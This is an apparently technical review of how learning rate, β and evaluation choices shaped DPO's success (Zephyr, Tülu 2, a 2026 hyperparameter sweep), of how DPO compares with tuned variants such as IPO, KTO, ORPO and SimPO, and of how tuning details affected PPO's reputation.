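Zephyr was built on Mistral 7B and trained with UltraFeedback data. The papers that introduced them both date from October 2023, the same month as the Zephyr paper, so Zephyr could hardly have appeared much sooner, whatever learning rates people had been using over the summer. Its success came with a new base model and new preference data, and GPT-4 judged the result.

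Tülu 2 helps separate the effects of some of these changes. It used Llama 2 instead of Mistral, a different mixture of SFT data and a different implementation of DPO, and DPO still raised its scores, so neither Mistral nor Hugging Face's code was essential. But the two projects shared a learning rate, a preference dataset and a judge, so comparing them can't show which of those three mattered most.

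Lambert suspected at the time that something about UltraFeedback was helping DPO. His 2024 lecture compares the datasets more directly, though he marked the results as preliminary. Starting from the same 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model, DPO on Anthropic's human-labelled dialogues brought small improvements in chat, safety and truthfulness, and DPO on UltraFeedback brought larger ones. Rafailov and colleagues had used Anthropic's dialogues for their chat experiments, and the July 2023 runs used them too. Someone who set the learning rate correctly that summer could therefore still have seen unimpressive results.

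The choice of judge may also have made DPO look better. GPT-4 had rated the answers in UltraFeedback, and it then graded the models trained on those ratings. Interconnects calls this a possible form of test contamination that is hard to measure, and Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 tends to favour models trained on its own outputs. UltraFeedback also contained some questions from TruthfulQA, a test on which both Zephyr and Tülu 2 did very well. DPO sharply lowered both models' scores on TyDi QA, a multilingual question-answering test. A team that relied mainly on TyDi QA could have rejected these models, which helped make DPO popular.

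Tunstall and colleagues did check how much DPO itself contributed, by training Mistral 7B in four ways.

| Training | MT-Bench score | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT for one epoch | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| The same SFT, then imitation of the best UltraFeedback answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| The same SFT, then DPO for one epoch | 7.00 | 86.1% |

Imitating UltraFeedback's best answers lowered the scores on both MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, so good answers alone do not explain Zephyr's success. One epoch of DPO on the comparisons raised the MT-Bench score by 0.36. But even at Zephyr's learning rate, it raised the AlpacaEval score by only 0.4 points, well within the uncertainty of about 1.2 points on each score, although the paper describes a large increase on both tests. The released model, trained with three epochs of DPO, reached 90.6% on AlpacaEval.

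The evidence for choosing three epochs was thin. Lambert wrote that people often regarded MT-Bench differences as small as those in Zephyr's comparison of epochs as noise, and that research labs commonly just go with the highest score. He said the Tülu 2 team settled on three epochs "for mostly vibes reasons".

### Bugs in the original recipe

In *Instructions to Replicate Zephyr-7b-β*, Hugging Face later disclosed two problems with Zephyr's training. Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, had found a few thousand incorrect preference labels in UltraFeedback, and a bug in TRL's learning-rate schedule had ended the SFT stage early. After accounting for both problems, the team found that one epoch of DPO with β at 0.01 performed about as well as the original three epochs with β at 0.1.

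The new β is ten times smaller, so the gap between two answers has to grow ten times larger before the pair's effect on the weights weakens by the same amount. This means a model can change more in a single pass. The instructions don't give separate results for the corrected data, the repaired schedule and the new settings, so it is hard to tell whether the repairs changed which settings were best or whether the team found a recipe that needs less compute by searching more.

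The Tülu 2 team had copied the earlier recipe, which the Zephyr team had chosen with flawed data and an SFT stage that stopped too soon. The recipe still worked on a larger model with different SFT, which suggests that DPO on UltraFeedback did not need very precise values of β or the number of epochs to do reasonably well. Neither project published a test of whether the same was true of the learning rate.

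### A systematic sweep, three years later

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) studied how DPO's results depend on the learning rate and β. They used five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and three Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion. Each model went through SFT and then one epoch of DPO on about 259,000 preference pairs from Dolci, the collection of training data used for Olmo 3.

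The team trained every model with the same nine combinations of learning rate (1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶) and β (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04). They added more combinations for the Qwen models, up to 18 for the 4-billion-parameter one, with learning rates as low as 8 × 10⁻⁸ and as high as 8 × 10⁻⁶. They also repeated the nine shared combinations with UltraFeedback on all five Qwen models. The 142 DPO runs took about 11,800 GPU-hours in total, including evaluation.

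They scored each model on eleven tests. Four were chat tests in which another language model compares or grades answers: MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and an Elo rating, where the gap between two models' scores predicts how often one will beat the other. The other seven had fixed answers or rules and covered science, mathematics, common sense, truthfulness and instruction following.

On the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst of 16 settings were about 295 Elo points apart, which means the best would win 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO's gain over the SFT model was 176 points, or a win rate of 73%. The worst settings scored below the SFT model, so a team that happened to try only one of them would have concluded that DPO does harm. None of the settings was extreme, with learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 8 × 10⁻⁶ and β values from 0.01 to 0.08.

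Each setting was trained with only one seed, so some of the 295-point gap between the best and worst may be noise. If all 16 settings were equally good and their scores were normally distributed, the best and worst would be 3.5 standard deviations apart on average, so noise alone would need a standard deviation of about 84 Elo points to produce the gap. That would be very large, but Mahadik and colleagues did not measure how much repeated runs vary. The chat results for the 4-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter models are somewhat reassuring, because those models were trained separately and still ranked the nine shared settings in fairly similar orders.

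### Which test, which learning rate?

The best learning rate depended on both the model's size and the type of test.

| Qwen3 model | Best rate for chat tests | Best rate for static tests | Best rate for all eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8 × 10⁻⁶ (highest tried) | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.7 billion | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ (highest tried) | 8 × 10⁻⁶ (highest tried) |
| 4 billion | 4 × 10⁻⁷ (lowest tried) | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
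| 8 billion | 4 × 10⁻⁷ (lowest tried) | 4 × 10⁻⁶ (highest tried) | 10⁻⁶ |
| 14 billion | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ (highest tried) | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |

At 4 billion parameters, the best learning rate for static tests was five times the best rate for chat tests, and at 8 and 14 billion it was ten times as high. Two teams could therefore each tune DPO carefully and still disagree about the right learning rate because they cared about different abilities. Many of the best values lie at the edge of the tested range, so the true optimum may be outside it. For the chat tests, the 14-billion-parameter model gives the firmest evidence that very low rates suit larger models, because the experiments covered rates both above and below its best one.

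These results offer some support for the popular story about Zephyr. Its team judged it mainly on chat tests, and the larger Qwen models did best on chat tests at a learning rate close to Zephyr's. The match is partly a coincidence, though, because Mahadik and colleagues used different data and a batch four times larger.

The chat tests also agreed with each other much more than the static ones did. Rank correlation is 1 when two tests put the settings in the same order and −1 when the orders are reversed. It averaged 0.47 to 0.84 between pairs of chat tests, depending on model size, and −0.10 to 0.27 between pairs of static tests. Static tests measure different abilities, so some disagreement is expected, and chat tests may agree because their judges share the same biases. Replacing the Qwen judge with Google's Gemma 4 hardly changed the overall chat ranking for models of 1.7 billion parameters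 and above. But for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the two judges' rankings had a correlation of −0.27, so tuning on a very small model to save money could be misleading.

### Tuning on the wrong signal

Many researchers tune a model by its validation loss, which here is the DPO loss on preference pairs kept out of training. This loss takes little compute and needs no judge. Mahadik and colleagues evaluated this method with a score they call regret, which is 0 for the best setting tried and 1 for the worst. Choosing the setting with the lowest validation loss gave an average regret of 0.62 on chat tests and 0.50 on static tests. On the smallest model, it picked the worst setting for chat.

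Part of the problem is that β appears in the loss, so losses at different values of β aren't comparable. But even among learning rates with the same β, low loss did not reliably predict good overall results. The correlation between the two ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across the five sizes.

In a preliminary experiment, the team used a search program to minimize validation loss over 20 runs per model. The program chose a learning rate of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and the resulting model came 16th out of 18 on the chat tests. For the 14-billion-parameter model it chose 4.4 × 10⁻⁶, 11 times the best rate for chat in the main sweep, although the SFT models in the two experiments differed somewhat. A conscientious team in 2023 could likewise have tuned DPO by validation loss, ended up with a learning rate too high for chat, and reasonably thought it had given the method a fair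 trial.

### Does a good setting carry over?

Copying settings between model sizes worked in some cases and failed badly in others, even when the sizes were close. On the average over all eleven tests, the same one of the nine shared settings was best for both the 0.6-billion-parameter and 1.7-billion-parameter models. But when Mahadik and colleagues moved the best setting from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, it was almost the worst choice available, with a regret of 0.997. The best setting from the smallest model did much better at 8 billion, with a regret of 0.29.

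The pattern was clearer on chat tests alone. The settings ranked similarly on the two smallest models, with a correlation of 0.70, and on the three largest, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.82, but every correlation between the two groups was negative. Applying a ranking to another model family was risky too. For the average over all tests, the rankings for Qwen and Llama models of about 8 billion parameters had a correlation of −0.40.

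Changing the preference data caused some of the largest failures. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the best of the nine settings on Dolci was the worst on UltraFeedback, and vice versa. On UltraFeedback, every model did best at 4 × 10⁻⁶, the highest rate tried there. That is eight times Zephyr's rate on the same dataset, which at first looks like evidence against the popular story.

The number of updates may explain much of the difference. One epoch took 2,031 updates on Dolci but 469 on UltraFeedback, because UltraFeedback is smaller. The 8-billion-parameter model's best rates were 10⁻⁶ on Dolci and 4 × 10⁻⁶ on UltraFeedback. Multiplying the rate by the number of updates gives about 0.0020 for Dolci and 0.0019 for UltraFeedback. Zephyr's three epochs with small batches took nearly 6,000 updates, which gives about 0.003. On this rough measure, the three recipes moved their models by similar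 amounts, and Zephyr's rate was low partly because it took so many updates. The comparison is only suggestive, because β also differed and the best rate on UltraFeedback may lie above the range tried.

A short run on the target model was often a better guide than a setting from another model. After 600 updates, about 30% of a run on Dolci, the ranking of the settings correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90. At 4 billion parameters, the setting that led at that point also finished first.

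Teams with very little compute would still have to rely heavily on luck. Mahadik and colleagues used their results to simulate several search methods, including ones that learn from earlier runs. With enough compute for about two full runs, none did detectably better than choosing settings at random.

### Was it a mistake to copy Zephyr?

Judged by the 2026 sweep, copying Zephyr's settings to Tülu 2 was risky because it meant changing both the model family and the size. The settings were more likely to transfer because the Tülu 2 team kept the same preference dataset. Settings for chat also ranked in similar orders across the larger Qwen models, although that provides little direct evidence about a jump from 7 to 70 billion parameters. A full run took several weeks, so even a short trial of each of nine settings instead would have used a lot of compute.

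The copied settings also may not have been close to the best, even though the run succeeded. In the Elo results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the SFT model scored about 40% of the way up from the worst setting to the best, so a setting could fall more than halfway from best to worst and still improve on SFT. If DPO on Llama 2 behaved similarly, many settings would have succeeded at the first attempt, and the team would not have known how much performance it had missed.

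Zephyr's recipe is a reasonable starting point for a small hyperparameter search when training a model today. Mahadik and colleagues recommend tuning the learning rate and β together on the target model. They also recommend evaluating a chat model on several chat tests and checking for lower scores on static tests.

The sweep can't show why DPO took four months to catch on. Its main experiments stopped at a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁶, far below the 3 × 10⁻⁴ that practitioners were used to, and it did not include Zephyr's combination of rate and β. It also used newer base models, which may respond differently. Most importantly, it contains no record of what people tried in 2023, so it can show that bad luck was possible but not that it happened.

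The 2023 evidence better fits a delay with several causes. A learning rate hundreds of times too high would probably have ruined a DPO run, and some users may have made that mistake. But a rate close to Zephyr's had been available since May, while UltraFeedback and Mistral 7B arrived only shortly before Zephyr did. A direct test would be to train a base model from the summer of 2023 on Anthropic's dialogues and, separately, on UltraFeedback, using rates from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁴ and several seeds. If the Anthropic runs were disappointing at every rate and the UltraFeedback runs did well at 10⁻⁶, the delay was mainly due to a lack of better data. If both datasets worked well at 10⁻⁶ and failed at the rates people were used to, the popular story would be mostly right about the importance of the learning rate, though wrong about when the right value became known.

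## Do the variants of DPO beat it under controlled comparison?

DPO's results depend so much on the learning rate and β that a variant can appear better only because researchers unintentionally tuned DPO badly. When researchers tune DPO and its variants separately, the variants' large gains mostly shrink to a few points or disappear, although some variants still have real uses. Li tested 19 variants in a single experiment in March 2026 and found none that beat DPO, but the experiment was too small to show that the loss functions are equally good.

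### What IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO change

In DPO, widening the gap s_θ(x, y_w) − s_θ(x, y_l) between the two answers always lowers the loss a little further. If the judges nearly always pick the same answer, nothing in the data tells the model to stop, and β no longer keeps it close to the reference model. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline*, give this as the motive for identity preference optimization (IPO), which sets a target for the gap:

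$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\Big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With β at 0.1, the target is 5, so the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one should rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. The loss penalizes overshooting the target as much as falling short by the same amount.

Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) takes its name from two psychologists who studied how people judge gains and losses. It doesn't need pairs, only answers that somebody has marked as good or bad:

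$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}}=-\lambda_w\,\sigma\big(\beta s_\theta(x,y_w)-z\big)+\lambda_l\,\sigma\big(\beta s_\theta(x,y_l)-z\big)$$

Here z is β times the model's average drift from the reference, and λ_w and λ_l are the weights on good and bad answers. The method's main attraction is that a thumbs up or down costs less to collect than a comparison, as Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) note in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*.

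Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) drops the reference model and combines SFT and preference training in one stage:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=-\log p_w-\lambda\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w}-\log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\Big)$$

The probabilities p_w and p_l are the geometric means of the token probabilities in the preferred and rejected answers. The first term trains the model to imitate the preferred answer, as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and the second, weighted by λ, raises that answer's odds relative to the rejected one.

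Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, also removed the reference model. Their loss, simple preference optimization, divides each answer's log-probability by its length in tokens, |y|, and requires a margin γ between the two answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\Big)$$

SimPO argued that DPO trains the wrong quantity. DPO scores an answer relative to a reference model, but generation uses no reference model and is guided roughly by the average log-probability of the tokens. Among the training pairs that DPO had learned to rank correctly, almost half still had a lower average log-probability for the preferred answer. Training on the average, which divides by length, should also stop the model from favouring answers just because they are long.

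### How good was SimPO's DPO baseline?

Meng and colleagues took tuning more seriously than many researchers. They warned that earlier papers might have used weak baselines, and they searched four learning rates, from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, for every method. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length. For the "base" columns they did their own SFT, and for the "instruct" columns they started from a company's finished chat model and had it write new answers for the preference pairs.

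| Loss | Settings tried | Mistral 7B base | Mistral 7B instruct | Llama 3 8B base | Llama 3 8B instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 12 | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| IPO | 16 | 11.8 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 35.6 |
| KTO | 12 | 13.1 | 24.5 | 14.2 | 33.1 |
| ORPO | 16 | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| SimPO | 48 | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

IPO, KTO and ORPO all lost to DPO in all four columns, and Meng and colleagues remarked that many variants had no advantage over the original. SimPO beat DPO in all four, but it was tuned over 48 settings and DPO over 12. The extra settings probably explain only a little of SimPO's lead. If scores for both methods followed the same bell curve, the best of 48 would beat the best of 12 by about 0.6 standard deviations on average. For that to produce SimPO's leads of 3.8 to 6.4 points, the standard deviation between settings would have to be about 6 to 11 points.

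A more serious problem is the range of β. Meng and colleagues tried 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for DPO. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025), Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues later trained similar models on the same datasets and searched down to 0.001. DPO did best at 0.003 on Llama 3.1 8B and at 0.005 on Mistral 7B, both below the lowest value in the SimPO paper's search.

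The wider search seems to have helped DPO catch up. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, Meng and colleagues reported that SimPO beat DPO by 23.4 to 15.9 on the Llama base model. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' runs, SimPO scored 21.5 and DPO 19.0, so about a third of the lead remained, with overlapping confidence intervals. The two teams used slightly different Llama models, so this comparison is rough. But SimPO's remaining lead can't come from a larger search, because this time it was tried with seven settings at a single learning rate, while DPO was tried with 18 settings.

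### Twenty losses at one learning rate

Li instead gave every loss the same learning rate. The experiment covered 20 losses, including DPO, with five seeds each. Every run started from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 chat model and was tested on GSM8K.

| Loss | Mean score | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
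| IPO | 52.4% | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5% | 2.1 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.7% | 5.1 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

Li used the Bonferroni correction to allow for lucky results among 19 comparisons. It divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, giving 0.0026. By that standard, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. But in Li's 7-billion-parameter runs, SimPO came first, about two points ahead of DPO.

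Li concluded that practitioners can safely use plain DPO and that changing the loss makes a difference of about one point. Li compares this with *Are GANs Created Equal?*, a 2018 study by Lucic and colleagues of GANs, which are image generators that learn by trying to fool a second network. Hundreds of papers had claimed to improve on the original GAN, but according to Li, Lucic and colleagues found that most variants did not significantly outperform it under controlled conditions.

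The parallel may be right, but finding no difference with five seeds is weak evidence that there isn't one. Given how much the DPO and ORPO scores varied, ORPO would have needed a lead of about 6 points to pass the corrected threshold. Without the correction, the 95% interval for its lead runs from about 1 to 7 points. Li states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, which can't be right. If a variant's scores varied as much as DPO's, that would take about 150 runs of each method at the corrected threshold.

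The seed bug that Li discovered adds to the doubt. Li's Appendix A reports that 12 of the 20 loss functions ended training with exactly the same loss value under all five seeds, so each one's five runs were really one run. Yet the results show a spread for every loss function, including 2.3 points for DPO. Identical models should give identical answers, because Li had them always pick the most likely next token. Li doesn't explain the spread or name the 12 loss functions, so the p-values are hard to interpret.

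Li fixed the bug and retrained SFT, DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO at 1.5 billion parameters with three seeds, and ran a smaller check at 3 billion (Appendix G). SimPO remained far behind at both sizes. Li did not rerun the other 16 losses, including ORPO, or any 7-billion-parameter model. In the repaired runs, IPO averaged 52.2% and DPO 49.1%, and every IPO seed beat every DPO seed. With three seeds, this is only a hint that IPO was better on this test at these settings.

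### Why did SimPO do so badly, and then so well?

Li ran SimPO with a β of 0.1, the usual value for DPO, rather than the 2.0 to 2.5 that Meng and colleagues recommend. This contradicts Li's statement that each variant ran with its published default settings.

The two numbers mean different things in each loss, because SimPO averages log-probability over an answer's tokens while DPO sums it. With Li's settings of β at 0.1 and γ at 0.5, the preferred answer reaches SimPO's margin only when its average log-probability is 5 higher than the rejected answer's, which makes its typical token about 148 times as likely as the rejected answer's. With β at 2 and γ at 1, the difference only has to be 0.5, which makes the typical token 1.6 times as likely. Li's settings would therefore have kept the loss pushing the two answers apart at almost full strength throughout training.

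When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned SimPO for mathematics on larger Qwen 2.5 models, the best β was 20, the highest they tried and 200 times Li's value. SimPO still scored below DPO on GSM8K, but only by 4.0 points at 7 billion parameters and 1.5 at 14 billion. AlphaPO, a relative of SimPO that reshapes its reward, finished 8 points below DPO in Li's table but only about one point below it in the tuned comparison, averaged over six mathematics tests. Model size and training data also differed between the studies, so tuning may not explain the whole change. Still, Li's argument that tuning each method separately was unlikely to change the conclusion looks doubtful, at least for the variants at the bottom of the table.

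SimPO's first place at 7 billion parameters isn't secure either. Li's main score counts only answers in the exact format requested. Under a more lenient rule for finding the final number, DPO led with 85.0%, and SimPO came fourth of five methods with 81.0%, barely ahead of SFT. So the change from worst to best depends partly on the scoring rule.

### Giving each loss its own search

The comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues used 651 GPU-days, more than 60 times as many GPU-hours as Li's whole project. They tested eight losses, trying at least six values of β for each, usually with three or four learning rates. On an easy task, summarizing Reddit posts with a 3-billion-parameter model, models trained with seven of the eight losses won between 90% and 93% of comparisons with the reference summaries, against 36% for SFT alone. With the same model on general chat data, no loss was clearly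 best either.

Differences appeared with larger models, where "pairwise" losses outscored "pointwise" ones. The pairwise losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) depend on the difference between the two answers' scores. The pointwise losses (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT) largely raise the preferred answer's score and lower the rejected one's separately. On Llama 3.1 8B, the pairwise losses scored between 19.0 and 21.5 on Arena-Hard and the pointwise ones between 13.5 and 17.3. Of the 70 ways to split the eight methods into two groups of four, this one gave the biggest difference on every chat measure, for a p-value of 1/70, or about 0.014.

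All four pointwise losses had more settings to choose from than DPO, so unequal searches don't obviously explain the result. Three of them did best at the lowest learning rate tried, though, so a wider search might have narrowed the gap. A lucky setting is a less likely explanation, because every pairwise loss still beat every pointwise one on AlpacaEval 2 when the team averaged each loss's three best settings. The same division appeared with Mistral 7B, and in mathematics with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

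Some prompts get high scores for all their answers and others get low scores for all. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that a pointwise loss wastes training on removing this difference even when each prompt's answers are already ranked correctly. They found the same effect in small neural networks trained on synthetic scores, where pointwise and pairwise losses performed alike until the team added this kind of bias between prompts.

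ORPO did very well in this study after the team gave it a separate SFT stage, removed its imitation term and added a β. On Llama 3.1 8B, the original one-stage version scored 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and the two-stage version scored 24.1%, close to DPO's 23.4%. In a further experiment with more SFT data, tuning β added 3.5 points. ORPO can apparently match DPO in chat, but only without the single-stage training that made it attractive.

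According to the paper's summary, all the methods were similar to DPO or worse after tuning. This slightly understates the results of SimPO and ORPO, which scored about two points higher than DPO on Arena-Hard at 8 billion parameters. But that lead is within the uncertainty, and it isn't consistent. In mathematics at 14 billion parameters, DPO and ORPO tied at an average of 32.8%, while IPO averaged 32.3% and SimPO 31.5%.

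Two other tuned comparisons also found little difference between the best scores. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) ran a grid search over DPO, SimPO and a version of DPO that divides by answer length, and their best scores were within 0.05 points of each other on average. Spangher and colleagues, at Google, tuned 17 methods on a 2-billion-parameter model, searching three values for each of three settings for every method. DPO and IPO both finished in the top group. That study could have missed modest differences because its win rates came from 200 prompts and a judge that was right about 70% of the time. It also used a version of DPO that collects new preferences during training, and left out SimPO and ORPO.

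### What the variants are good for

Some variants seem to depend less on finding the right settings. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*, SimPO and length-normalized DPO did better than plain DPO on average across the settings tried. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found something similar on Mistral 7B in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*. DPO did well on MT-Bench only at β = 0.01, and some other values made it worse than the SFT model, while SimPO improved on SFT over a range of settings. MT-Bench has only 80 questions and separates methods poorly, and Liao and colleagues were introducing a rival loss. Still, a researcher who used DPO's usual β of 0.1 in that experiment would have had a very weak baseline.

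SimPO also needs fewer resources than DPO. In Meng and colleagues' tests, it cut running time by about 20% and memory per GPU by about 10% because it has no reference model to run. They acknowledge that DPO could use as little memory if its software ran the reference model before training, but most implementations didn't do this. Their best SimPO model, built on Google's Gemma 2 9B, rose from 36th to 25th place in Chatbot Arena, so human voters favored it as well as the GPT-4 judge. However, that result compares SimPO with the original Gemma model, not with DPO trained on the same data.

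Some versions of DPO have adopted SimPO's practice of dividing a response's log-probability by its length. When Meng and colleagues removed this division from SimPO, its AlpacaEval score on the Mistral base model fell from 21.5 to 11.9, below DPO's. *AlphaPO* (2025) traces the idea to ORPO, credits SimPO with establishing it, and names Tülu as a project that adopted it. The Olmo 3 models also use a version of DPO that divides by length. Rankings of whole methods miss this kind of success, where a variant loses its separate identity because others adopt its best part.

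ORPO may be strongest at mathematics. Meng and colleagues tested all their chat models on GSM8K, and ORPO beat DPO in three of the four setups, by 42.2% to 21.8% on the Mistral base model. They had no stake in ORPO's success, so their result usefully supports its lead in Li's table. They attribute the result to the imitation term, which keeps the preferred answer likely. DPOP, second in Li's table, also does this, by penalizing any fall in the preferred answer's probability. Plain SFT scored 54.4% in Li's repaired runs, slightly above ORPO, so imitation alone could account for ORPO's lead.

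Chen and colleagues found, however, that losses that strictly protect the preferred answer made training more stable but often gave worse chat results than losses without that protection. A variant can therefore be better than DPO for one purpose and worse for another, even when both are well tuned.

### Loss functions, data and model size

Li estimates that model size changes scores by about 50 points and the choice of loss by about one. The 50-point estimate compares models of 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the two Qwen models were already 56 points apart before Li trained either of them. The one-point estimate is hard to reconcile with Li's own table, where scores differ by almost 16 points across losses, or with the 3-point gap between DPO and IPO in the repaired runs.

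In the tuned mathematics results, the effect of model size is closer to the effect of the loss. At 14 billion parameters, Gorbatovski and colleagues' eight losses each improved on SFT by 6.8 to 8.8 points, so the choice among them changed the score by at most 2 points. Doubling the model from 7 to 14 billion parameters raised DPO's score by 2.6 points. Moving to a much larger model matters far more than the choice of loss, but only doubling the model's size may not.

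There is less evidence on the effect of data. In the SimPO paper, DPO scored 22 points higher on the Llama chat model with newly generated pairs than on the base model with the standard ones, but the chat model was already 20 points ahead before preference training. Chen and colleagues isolated the effect of the data better. They had a model write five answers to each prompt, then chose the best and worst either by a reward model's scores or through a series of direct comparisons by a larger language model. Choosing by direct comparison raised AlpacaEval win rates by 15% with DPO, 20% with SimPO and 27% with CPO, a loss with an imitation term. These gains may be overstated, because Chen and colleagues were promoting their own way of choosing pairs, but it helped with all three losses.

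If a team has already chosen its model, these results favour starting with DPO or another pairwise loss, tuning it on that model, and improving the preference data before trying other losses. Teams that care mainly about mathematics also have a reason to test adding an imitation term. If a new variant beats DPO by 5 or 10 points, the first things to check are which β values and learning rates its inventors tried for DPO, and whether the best ones were at the edge of the range tested.

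## Which methods were written off before they were properly tuned?

PPO is the clearest example of a method that researchers dismissed too early. Many academics came to see it as weaker than DPO, and many open-model developers later dropped it for long reasoning tasks. It did much better in both cases once people tuned it carefully. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) and steering with sparse autoencoders also regained some of their reputation when researchers re-examined them, although part of the early criticism of each still holds.

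### What makes PPO hard to tune

PPO turns its value network's predictions of reward into an "advantage" for each token, which is positive if things went better than predicted from that point on. The usual formula is generalized advantage estimation:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1}\lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

T is the length of the answer in tokens, s_t is the prompt plus the answer so far, V is the value network's prediction, and r_t is the reward given at token t, which is usually zero until the last token. δ_t measures how much the expected reward rose or fell at token t.

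The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the later tokens count. At λ = 1 the intermediate predictions cancel out, leaving the actual reward minus the prediction at token t. This estimate is right on average but noisy, because the reward also depends on everything the model wrote afterwards. A lower λ reduces the noise but adds error from the value network and weakens the signal from the final reward. At λ = 0.95, a common default from work on simulated robots and video games, a token 100 places before the end receives only 0.6% of that signal.

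The penalty for drifting from the starting model, called the KL penalty, also needs tuning, and its best value depends on the reward model. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried several penalties on a 13-billion-parameter model. Overall performance fell sharply as they lowered the penalty from 0.05 with a reward model of the same size, but a lower penalty worked better with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The best value also depended on the test. Scores on AlpacaEval 2 were highest at the weakest penalty they tried, but scores on school mathematics dropped.

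### An older lesson about PPO

PPO's reputation rests partly on details that its original description barely mentioned. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) compared PPO with TRPO, an older algorithm that limits the size of each update with an explicit constraint. They found nine features in the standard PPO code that the TRPO baselines had lacked, such as rescaling the rewards and lowering the learning rate during training. They then trained simulated robots with each algorithm, with and without such features, using at least 80 runs for each estimate.

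| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the extra features | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the extra features | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

On Hopper, adding the features to TRPO raised its reward by 423, while switching from plain TRPO to plain PPO raised it by only 99. On Humanoid, TRPO with the features beat PPO. Tuning may partly explain that win, because Engstrom and colleagues searched over combinations of features for TRPO but took PPO's from OpenAI's published code. They also tested PPO without its clipping rule, supposedly its key idea. With everything else tuned, this version beat plain PPO on all three robots.

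The results that two language-model papers report for "PPO" may therefore come from quite different algorithms, and the failure of one is weak evidence about the other.

### Was DPO really better than PPO?

By early 2024, DPO had produced many of the best results on academic benchmarks, while ChatGPT and Claude had been trained with PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, suspected that academic versions of PPO were not very good. They trained Code Llama, Meta's programming model, on APPS, a set of programming problems at three levels of difficulty. The table shows the share of problems that the 34-billion-parameter version solved within five attempts.

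| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| PPO with a batch size of 64 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| The same, with normalized advantages | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| The same, with a larger batch | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| The same, with a moving reference model | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

Normalizing means rescaling the advantages in each batch to a standard size. A moving reference model slowly follows the model being trained, so that the KL penalty doesn't keep the trained model too close to its starting point. Someone who stopped at the second row would have concluded that PPO makes a model much worse at programming.

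Xu and colleagues credit the larger batch with the biggest benefit, but normalization helped more at every difficulty level in their results. They added the changes one after another, so the effect of a larger batch by itself is unclear. PPO also needed a large enough model. At 7 billion parameters, it solved 29.4% of the introductory problems, slightly fewer than the 30.0% SFT solved.

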